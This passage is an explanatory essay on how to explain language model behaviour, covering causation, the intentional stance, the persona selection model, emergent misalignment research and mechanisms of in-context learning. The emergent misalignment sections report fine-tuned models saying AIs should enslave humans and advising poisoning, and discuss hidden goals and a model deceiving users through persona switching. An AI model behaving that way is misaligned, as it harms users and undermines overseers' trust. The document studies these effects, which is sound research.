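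The interventionist reply, associated with the philosopher James Woodward, starts from a different idea of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X by an intervention would change Y. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would still have pecked if the triangle had been crimson, but not if it had been blue. "It pecked because the triangle was red" is therefore a better causal explanation than "it pecked because the triangle was scarlet", although the more detailed description is also true.

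Replacing "spider" with "ant", which changed a model's answer from 8 legs to 6, has the same structure. Presumably, many slightly different activation patterns could represent "spider" and still lead to 8. If so, the answer depends on which animal the model represents, and a full list of activations includes many details that don't affect the answer.

Michael Baumgartner objected that nobody can change a higher-level property while holding its lower-level basis fixed. Turning "spider" into "ant" always means changing activations, so the activations may be the only cause of the change in output. Woodward replied that it makes no sense to hold the basis fixed, because the property and its basis are not rival causes. A defender of Kim can still say that the interventionist has shown only that recognition is relevant to the output, not that it produces the output. Relevance of this kind seems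 to be enough for explaining language models, because researchers who establish it know what to change and what will happen if they do.

Krakauer and colleagues describe a case in which a higher-level description gives much better control. Monkeys and people can learn the hidden rule behind a set of symbols by trial and error, and a characteristic pattern develops in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. A spoken explanation can produce this pattern in people within minutes. Nobody could have chosen the sounds of that explanation without knowing what it meant, even though, as Kim could correctly reply, it reaches the brain as sound waves and nerve signals.

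The interventionist reply works only if it does not matter how one changes the higher-level property. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave a medical example in 2004. Doctors once discussed total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but one kind of cholesterol is associated with more disease and another with less, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind goes up. A summary of a language model can fail in the same way. If two methods of making a chatbot "less confident" had opposite effects on how often it invented papers, researchers would need to divide confidence into properties with more consistent effects.

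## Explaining a model by beliefs, traits and characters

Most people explain a chatbot's behavior the way they explain each other's. They might say that Claude thought Karpathy had written the ImageNet paper, or that it was too proud to admit ignorance. Such explanations are short and easy to understand, but they are also easy to invent after the fact, so they need the same tests as explanations based on circuits or scaling laws.

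### The intentional stance

In work that began in 1971, Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting a system. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the state of every part. From the design stance, we assume the system works as its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict it will act accordingly. A chess player facing a computer cannot follow its millions of operations but can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

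The intentional stance is justified only when it predicts something that we could not have predicted as easily without it. Otherwise, everything could count as a believer. Dennett considered describing a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we could already predict that without giving it beliefs or desires.

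In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett connected this to compression. Suppose a black-and-white picture has 10,000 dots, so recording it dot by dot takes 10,000 bits. If it shows regular stripes with 100 dots the wrong colour, we can describe the stripes in a sentence and list the exceptions. Picking out one dot takes 14 bits, so the list takes about 1,400 bits. Dennett held that a pattern is real if it allows a description, even an imperfect one, that is shorter than the full record. By this standard, a chatbot's trait is real if naming the trait lets us describe the chatbot's answers without listing them one by one.

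A trait that is real in this sense may not correspond to any single part of the machine. Dennett gave the example of a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicted its play, although no line of the program stated such a rule. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard, arguing that beliefs are inner representations that cause behaviour. Researchers can apply both standards to a language model. Describing the model by a trait would be more than figurative if the trait predicted answers to new questions and if changing something inside the model changed all the behaviour that the trait is supposed to explain.

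### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present the most developed psychological theory of chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They say the idea is not original to them and that they aimed to name it and collect the evidence.

Their first claim is that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots. It learns this by predicting a great deal of text that requires keeping track of what each character knows and wants, such as a story in which a woman asks a colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. Their second claim is that post-training selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. On this view, the beliefs and traits belong to the Assistant rather than to the network, much as indecision belongs to Hamlet rather than to the paper he is printed on.

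The theory predicts that when developers reward a response to a prompt, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would respond that way. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any German responses. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. In another, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also wrote that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century.

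Marks and colleagues also cite chatbots' ordinary behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AIs in stories. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from training, because any system that had learned the statistics of human writing might produce "our ancestors", whether or not it represented a character.

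The remaining evidence comes from inside the network. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in the activations, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil and sycophancy:

persona vector = average activations under an "evil" instruction − average activations under a kind one

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations makes the model show the trait more strongly. Another group found an "Assistant Axis", which separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. The axis also exists in models that have only been pretrained, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. We would expect this if post-training selected an existing character instead of building a new one.

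Chatbots also behave in ways that no ordinary character would. Some have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then correct in the same answer. Marks and colleagues attribute this to limits in the model that writes the character, just as a novelist who does not know the boiling point of water cannot write a competent chemist. That is plausible, but if human-like behaviour counts as support for the theory and strange behaviour is blamed on flaws in the simulation, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Experiments that use the theory to predict how training will change a model are a fairer test.

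### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, and a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the responses did not mention the flaws.

The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and advised a user fed up with her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley's group called the effect emergent misalignment.

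They also made two control datasets (described in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. Since the model learned to produce exactly the same code in the second control, the broad misalignment in the original experiment must have depended on what the code meant in its context.

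### An inferred character

The persona selection model has a ready explanation. A person who slips security flaws into someone else's code is probably not a conscientious helper, so training on such code is evidence about who the Assistant is. With invented numbers, an ideal reasoner would update like this:

| | Helpful character | Malicious character |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 99% | 1% |
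| Chance of writing flawed code that nobody requested | 2% | 50% |
| Probability after one example | 80% | 20% |
| Probability after two examples | 14% | 86% |

If the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, both characters are about equally likely to provide it, so the probabilities stay at 99% and 1%, which matches the control. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, compares the difference this request makes to the difference between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play.

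The explanation is incomplete. By the same calculation, an ideal reasoner would be nearly convinced after a few examples, but The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on 500 different examples showed little misalignment. Even with 6,000, most answers were harmless. A careless programmer would also explain the code at least as well as a malicious one, and careless programmers are much more common. Without an independent measure of how probable each character is under the model, the theory can better explain why the models' behavior got worse in general than why they praised Nazis.

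### Features that researchers can measure and change

Researchers can identify which characters are involved by examining a model's activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on flawed code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They then selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and tested each by adding its direction to the activations.

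Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and Wang's group called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, and strengthening one of them produced factual errors. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. "Evil" may therefore be too coarse a description, as total cholesterol was for heart disease.

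The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity had already risen substantially, but the chatbot's answers to the usual test questions still showed no misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the claim that the characters come from pretraining.

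### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

Neither account explains why training did not produce a model that writes bad code and is otherwise unchanged. Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that it is easier for a model to learn to give harmful advice in general than to give it only about medicine, which requires the same change plus a condition. They trained a model whose bad advice was mostly limited to medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to give harmful advice more broadly, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights.

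This account predicts that narrow solutions will be hard to find without such pressure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find them by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

The account also predicts that a model will learn the condition if the training data reward doing so. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But the rate was 25% when they told the model to put its answers in a code template. The helpful conversations had apparently taught it to misbehave mainly in contexts that resembled the insecure code.

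These explanations mostly fit together. Wang's group suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona because the persona makes the bad examples more probable, and that the persona's other behaviour then becomes more likely too. On this view, learning theory explains why training takes the shortcut, the features show what changes inside the model, and the character explains why teaching requests make a difference, which simplicity alone does not explain.

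The two explanations could still make different predictions. If the effect depends on villains in the training text, changing that text should change the effect, whereas a pure simplicity account gives villains no special role. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to pretraining made the finished assistant more malign, and adding benign descriptions had the opposite effect. This result supports the role of characters, but a direct test would repeat the insecure-code experiment on models pretrained with and without such text.

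### Lost restraint or distance from the training data

Two experiments count against the simpler explanation in *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, that fine-tuning broke the restraints post-training had added and returned the model to its default behaviour. If that were right, fine-tuning should have little effect on a model that never had safety training. But Wang's group fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Betley's group also compared their model with models trained to comply with dangerous requests, which gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often.

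Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They predicted misalignment from the model as it was before fine-tuning, by measuring how far each test question was from the average training prompt in the model's activations. The closer questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always rose as distance fell. They averaged answers over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest relationship, so a single answer is presumably harder to predict.

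Li and colleagues argue that an evil character would be evil everywhere. When they instructed models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was −0.66 in the instructed version, almost the same as the −0.65 in the fine-tuned version. They also assume that a persona must appear in every conversation. Dubiński's group suggests that models learn "conditional personas", which appear when a prompt resembles the training data. Such a persona could also produce the correlation with distance.

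Their results are harder to reconcile with a single internal direction for misalignment. They took a direction from a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical copy's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. A direction found by comparing averages can mix several features, including features for code, so this result does not rule out the more specific features found in GPT-4o. But researchers cannot assume that a "misalignment direction" found in one model will control another.

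### Is this anthropomorphism?

Critics say that talk of evil characters attributes human psychology to a statistical system. Marks and colleagues reply that the character is distinct from the network. It may be a mistake to say that the network wants something, but it is normal to discuss what a character wants, even a fictional one.

The reply works only to the extent that the character determines what the system does. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested this by replaying stories in which models played characters with assigned personalities and goals. At each decision, the researchers removed the persona and compared the model's choice with the character's. When the two differed, the model without the persona was more cautious. How well a character described itself in interviews did not predict how much its persona affected its choices, so a chatbot can describe a ruthless pirate accurately and still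 play him timidly. Marks and colleagues might attribute this timidity to the Assistant's influence, but a user who knew only the pirate's traits would predict the wrong choices.

Inconsistency also makes it hard to credit a model with a stable set of desires. The insecure-code model, for example, might recommend poison in one reply and give sensible advice in the next. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes treating a persona as a stable region in a space of traits whose dimensions are persona vectors. A model could then move between characters, but the proposal has predictive value only if it specifies in advance what causes those moves.

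### Fragile prompts and vague hypotheses

Small changes in wording can affect whether a model's answers are misaligned. Dubiński's group fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Li's group found that adding random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the researchers found that this effect depended largely on the length of the responses.

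GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching control dataset behaved well on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were worded like the dataset's teaching requests. GPT-4o showed no clear effect. The GPT-4.1 result means the character explanation needs amending, because a model that had learned only that the Assistant helps teachers should have been safe on both sets of questions.

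In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that this sensitivity is useful to researchers. They distinguish prompt engineering, which looks for wording that works, from prompt science, which varies the wording to test a claim about the model. A model always needs some prompt, so it has no prompt-free behaviour to uncover. If changing "road" to "fishing" brings out harmful answers, that shows what the model learned from the recipes.

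Holtzman and Tan also defend "productive vagueness", in which a hypothesis is only as precise as the researchers' understanding. Ordinary language allows this, whereas a claim about a direction in the activations has to specify the direction, and researchers may not yet know where to look. Nobody had to define reasoning in terms of weights to discover that asking a model to "think step by step" improved its answers to maths problems. Holtzman and Tan think that, in Marr's terms, prompting is best at revealing what a model does and why, while interpretability is best at showing how the network implements it.

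Emergent misalignment is a good example, although their paper does not use it. According to Quanta Magazine, Betley's group asked the fine-tuned model to rate the security of its code, and it answered 15 out of 100. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, a very vague question, and it answered 40. The researchers found the alarming answers only after they decided to investigate whether the model really was misaligned. Later groups turned the vague idea into measurable features and distances.

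A vague hypothesis is productive only if someone eventually makes it precise enough to be proved wrong. Chenhao Tan also co-wrote *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, which argues against the idea of a general evil persona. This is not a contradiction, because "the model has become evil" can be a good starting hypothesis even if it should later be dropped.

### Goals outside any persona

The Assistant's character could be real and still not explain everything the model does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, with its own alien goals and the Assistant as its mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character appears.

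They illustrate this last possibility with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the model deceives users although neither character is dishonest, so an inspector looking for a lying persona would find nothing. Follow-up questions might help distinguish the two cases, because Bob should also be ignorant of other events since 2020, while a lying Alice could discuss them.

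The evidence does not settle which picture is right. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to decide whether Claude would solve a problem about dice (heads) or help poison a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the model before post-training usually gave each side about 50%. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may influence what the model writes even when it is writing as the user.

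Outside conversations, there is little sign of a hidden agent. Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, treated the request as part of a computer file, and completed the file. But goals can develop without characters. Networks trained only by playing against themselves, without any human examples, have learned to pursue victory at chess and Go. Marks and colleagues think much longer post-training could produce something similar in language models. They did not notice their theory becoming less accurate as post-training grew during 2025, but they describe this as an intuition, not a measurement.

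## In-context learning explained at each level

A user can teach a language model a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt is a list of number pairs, with the last number missing:

1 2; 3 6; 5 10; 7

A capable model will probably continue with 14, because the second number in each pair is double the first. This ability, called in-context learning, became widely known through GPT-3 in 2020. The model's weights don't change, so whatever it learns about doubling from this prompt exists only in its activations. Researchers have explained the ability as inference about which task the examples come from, as an algorithm for fitting a line, as the operation of particular attention heads, and as a result of patterns in the training text. This prompt is enough to compare these explanations, and some of them conflict on a slightly altered version.

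### Inferring the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) starts from the fact that documents have themes. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers early that a text is a biography will predict the rest better, so pretraining rewards this kind of inference. Given the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish".

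The formula adds up the answers that each possible task would give, weighted by how probable the task is after reading the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose that the model has only two candidate tasks for the number pairs, "double it" and "add one", and that adding one is four times as common in its training text. Suppose also that in lists of either kind, each pair follows the rule 90% of the time and otherwise ends in one of ten wrong numbers, each with a probability of 1%.

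| Pairs read so far | Probability of "double it" | Probability that 14 follows 7 | Probability that 8 follows 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 19% | 72% |
| 1 2 | 20% | 19% | 72% |
| 1 2; 3 6 | 95.7% | 86% | 5% |
| 1 2; 3 6; 5 10 | 99.95% | 90% | 1% |

The first pair fits both rules, so it doesn't change the odds. The second is 90 times as probable under doubling (0.9 against 0.01), so it raises the odds of doubling from 1:4 to 22.5:1. The third multiplies the odds by 90 again. The value of the examples therefore depends on how well they separate the candidate tasks, and three copies of "1 2" would have left the odds at 1:4.

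Prompts like this are unnatural text, since a biography doesn't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still reach the best possible prediction, given enough examples, if each example provides more evidence about the task than the abrupt transitions between examples obscure. The proof assumes that the model has perfectly learned the distribution of its training text and that this text comes from a simple random process. They also trained small models on artificial documents with hidden themes and found that the themes were crucial for in-context learning. The LSTM, an older kind of network without attention, also learned in context from these documents. So in-context learning in general does not require attention heads, although a particular transformer may depend on them.

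Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model is useful even if a network only roughly approximates it, because the network's departures from it show what needs explaining in other terms. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a Bayesian account to large models and tries to extend it to activation steering, where researchers push the activations in a chosen direction. If steering a model towards doubling acts like a change in the prior, more steering should make up for fewer examples. A push that multiplied the odds by 90 would have the same effect as one informative pair.

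### Which tasks count as candidates?

The calculation above depends on the list of candidate tasks. Suppose a model trained only on lists of pairs in which the second number is 2 or 5 times the first receives "1 3; 3 9; 5 15; 7". If the candidates are only the multipliers from training, the model will pick 2, the closer fit, treat the differences as errors, and answer 14. If the candidates include every possible multiplier, it will answer about 21.

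*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls these the memorising and generalising predictors. Both use Bayes' rule, but the first has a prior over the training tasks and the second over the wider distribution those tasks came from. The researchers trained small transformers on three kinds of problem, including fitting lines and estimating the mixture of balls in an urn. The models behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few training tasks and like the generalising one when there were many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they often generalised first and memorised later, so longer training made them worse at new tasks.

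The claim that "the model is doing Bayesian inference" is therefore weaker than it sounds. It is consistent with both 14 and 21 as answers to the same prompt, and it can be tested only once someone specifies the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues do this with a formula that predicts which of the two a model will follow at each point in training.

### Fitting a line during a forward pass

A statistician might treat the pairs as points on a line through the origin, y = wx, and look for the multiplier w. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, could find w by improving a first guess step by step. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer without the softmax can carry out one such step.

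Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

w = (η / n) × Σ xy

where η is the learning rate and n is the number of examples. For the three doubling pairs, Σ xy is 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 5 × 10 = 70. With η at 0.06, w becomes 1.4, and the prediction for 7 is 9.8.

An attention layer can compute the same prediction without computing w explicitly. Let each pair's key be its first number and its value be its second number, and let the query be 7. Multiplying the query by each key and then by the matching value gives 14, 126 and 350. Their sum is 490, and multiplying it by η / n = 0.02 gives 9.8. Two more layers could take two more steps, bringing the prediction to 12.7 and then 13.6.

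von Oswald and colleagues then trained such layers on random line-fitting problems with ten inputs instead of one. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as a step of gradient descent. Matching answers alone would be weak evidence. But after correcting for scale, the researchers could also average the trained weights with the ones they had worked out by hand, and the resulting layer performed just as well.

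The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent. If all the numbers in the doubling example were ten times larger, a gradient descent step with the same learning rate would predict 9,800 instead of 140. When von Oswald's group gave their trained layer larger inputs than it had seen in training, its errors grew just as gradient descent's did. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for suitable random problems, a single layer of this kind cannot do better than one step of gradient descent.

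Deeper networks do better than plain gradient descent, which matched von Oswald and colleagues' deeper models only when they added a correction that transforms the inputs between steps. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained a full 16-layer transformer on problems with eight unknown multipliers. To tell algorithms apart, they used prompts with too few examples to determine the answer, where different methods make different guesses. On data without noise, the model's predictions were much closer to those of least squares, which finds the best-fitting line directly, than to those of one gradient step. The method that best fitted the model's predictions changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data, and large models behaved like ideal Bayesian predictors.

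With noisy data, the ideal method is often ridge regression, which pulls the multiplier towards zero to avoid overreacting to errors:

w = Σ xy / (Σ x² + λ)

For the doubling pairs, Σ x² is 35. With λ = 1, w is 70/36, or 1.94, and the prediction for 7 is 13.6. As Zhao explains, this is also exactly the mean of the Bayesian posterior if the multipliers and the errors both follow bell curves. The Bayesian and algorithmic accounts describe the same calculation here. Gradient descent with one fixed step is an alternative to both, since it predicts 9.8.

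Akyürek's group also proved that a transformer can carry out ridge regression by updating its solution one example at a time. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The group found more direct evidence by using nonlinear probes to decode the estimated multipliers from the late layers of their trained models, although probes alone cannot show that the model uses these estimates.

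### Do models trained on text fit lines?

The models in these experiments learned only from lists of solved problems, which are rare in the text that language models learn from. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that results about models trained only on such lists provide little evidence about language models.

Their main argument is that the order of examples affects in-context learning more than it affects gradient descent. One step of gradient descent on a set of examples adds up their effects, so their order makes no difference. They put eight labelled news items into a prompt for LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, in ten different orders, and its predictions changed considerably. When they instead fine-tuned the model on the same items, the order mattered much less, even with versions of gradient descent that process examples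 one by one. The two methods also raised the probabilities of different words. After fine-tuning on eight items, the model classified only 42% of news stories correctly. It took 512 items to reach 69%, which was comparable to its accuracy in context with a handful.

They also compared LLaMA's weights with the ones von Oswald's group had constructed. For a model of LLaMA's size, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the numbers in the query and key matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse than that.

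These results are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is the same as fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald's hypothesis, which concerns a small model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this small model by updating a single layer's value matrix, but they could not search every set of weights that might correspond to it. A transformer could also do the same calculation with a very different arrangement of weights.

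The order argument is also a problem for the simple Bayesian account, which Shen's group did not set out to test. Multiplying the odds by 1, 90 and 90 gives the same posterior in any order. Xie and colleagues' theory allows for order effects because it does not treat the examples in a prompt as independent, and their small models did show such effects. But someone who uses the two-task calculation to predict a chatbot's answers must also explain why the order matters.

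### Copying what came next

Now suppose the prompt ends with a number that has already appeared:

1 2; 3 6; 5 10; 3

The model could answer 6 without having any idea of doubling. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a circuit that does this with two attention heads in different layers. If each number is a single token, it works as follows:

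1. At every position, the earlier head copies information about the previous token. The position of the 6 now carries a mark that means "the token before me was 3".
2. At the final 3, the later head looks for positions with that mark and finds the 6.
3. The later head copies the 6, which raises its score as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. If a token A was followed by B earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B when A appears again. It works on random tokens, so a model can use it for pairs that never occurred in training. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted these two attention patterns between versions of a Pythia model to restore its ability to continue a repeated list.

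The original prompt ends with 7, which has not appeared before, so strict copying cannot predict what comes next. Olsson's group made the bolder claim that induction heads also play a major part in in-context learning more generally, including in large models. Because the weights of large models are hard to analyse, the group identified induction heads there by their copying behaviour. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), the theory gives a comprehensive account of models with only two attention layers but leaves out the feed-forward steps in full models.

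### Heads that carry the task

Other heads seem better suited to the original prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), by Eric Todd and colleagues, looked for the heads with the largest effect on tasks such as turning singular words into plurals. In the model GPT-J, these heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Some were not induction heads, because they did not show the copying pattern on repeated random tokens.

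Researchers could adapt the test for such a head to the number pairs. They would first average the head's output over many doubling prompts. They would then shuffle the answers in a new prompt, for example "1 10; 3 2; 5 6; 7", so that the examples no longer show doubling. Finally, they would run the model on this prompt and replace the head's output with the average. If this makes 14 more probable, the head carries information about doubling. The combined output of several such heads is called a function vector.

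Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They switched heads off by replacing their outputs with an average, and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In their first test, removing either kind lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so some of the drop could have come from heads that do both jobs.

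They therefore removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy, and the gap widened as models grew.

Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from how researchers measure in-context learning. Olsson's group measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. This makes sense because long texts repeat names and phrases that a model can copy. But a model can do well on this measure without being good at picking up a task from ten examples, and researchers have called both abilities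 "in-context learning".

The comparison is slightly unfair to induction heads because Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but chose induction heads for copying random tokens. However, they used separate tasks to select and test the heads, so the result is not circular. Finding a head that carries "double it" also doesn't explain how the network extracted that instruction from the examples, or how later layers apply it to 7.

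### How these heads form

In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Their copying scores rose sharply and then levelled off. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Accuracy on prompts with examples began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterwards.

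Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a stepping stone, so induction heads could be important for acquiring the ability even if a finished model can mostly do without them. To test this, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. Alternatively, the heads may do several jobs and copy less as they take on new ones, although this fits less well with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that do little copying.

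The training data affect whether a model learns to use its context. If 6 follows 3 in every training document, the model can store the pair in its weights. If 3 has a different partner in each document but keeps the same one throughout a document, the model has to find the partner earlier in the document. Ordinary text is often like this. A rare surname may appear ten times in one article and in almost no others. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that this burstiness and a large number of rare categories each made small transformers more likely to learn from context. With evenly spread data, the models stored the answers in their weights.

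The sudden appearance of induction heads has a plausible mathematical explanation, because neither half of the circuit is useful without the other. In a simple model, let a and b measure how well the network has learned the two steps, and let the benefit be a × b. The pressure to improve a is then proportional to b, and vice versa. If both start at 0.01, they grow slowly at first and then faster:

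| Share of the waiting time | a and b | Benefit (a × b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 1% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 10% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

Starting from 0.0001 would double the wait. In 2023 Gautam Reddy developed a more realistic version of this idea for a small attention-only network, which learns three nested parts of the computation one after another. Such models explain why the change is abrupt, but forecasting it in a large language model would also require knowing how strongly the training text rewards each part.

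Wurgaft and colleagues have a formula for the timing of a different change, the switch from generalising to memorising:

log odds of memorising = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data, and ΔK is the extra penalty for its complexity, which they estimate by compressing the code and data it needs. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence builds up. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the model generalises. Later, the better fit wins. The switch comes when the two sides balance:

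N = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets makes the switch happen four times later. Adding training tasks raises ΔK, since there is more to memorise, and lowers ΔL, so the delay should grow faster than the number of tasks. It did in the experiments, although the last two measured times drifted away from the prediction. If ΔL is close to zero, the model may never switch.

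The framework predicted the transformers' outputs without access to their weights. It needed only three fitted constants for 11 training runs, and its predictions accounted for about 97% of the variation on average across the line-fitting experiments. However, the models were small, and two strategies explain nearly all of their behavior in these settings. The main tests also used sequences from the training tasks, so they do not show that the framework would predict the transformers' answers on new tasks.

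### One prompt, three answers

Several of these accounts can be true at once. Ridge regression can be Bayesian inference, as the bell-curve case shows, and an attention head can carry out part of either computation. When von Oswald's group gave a two-layer model the inputs and answers as separate tokens, the first layer learned to merge each input with its answer just before the model's performance jumped to the level of one gradient step. This merging resembles the first half of an induction circuit, but the second layer then fit a line instead of copying.

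A prompt that contains a mistake can separate the accounts:

1 2; 3 7; 5 10; 3

The Bayesian reader with two candidate tasks treats the 7 as an error and still assigns doubling a probability of 95.7%, so its best answer is 6. Least squares uses all three pairs to estimate a multiplier of 2.09, which gives 6.3. An induction head copies the 7. These predictions about the same output conflict, even if they come from different levels of explanation.

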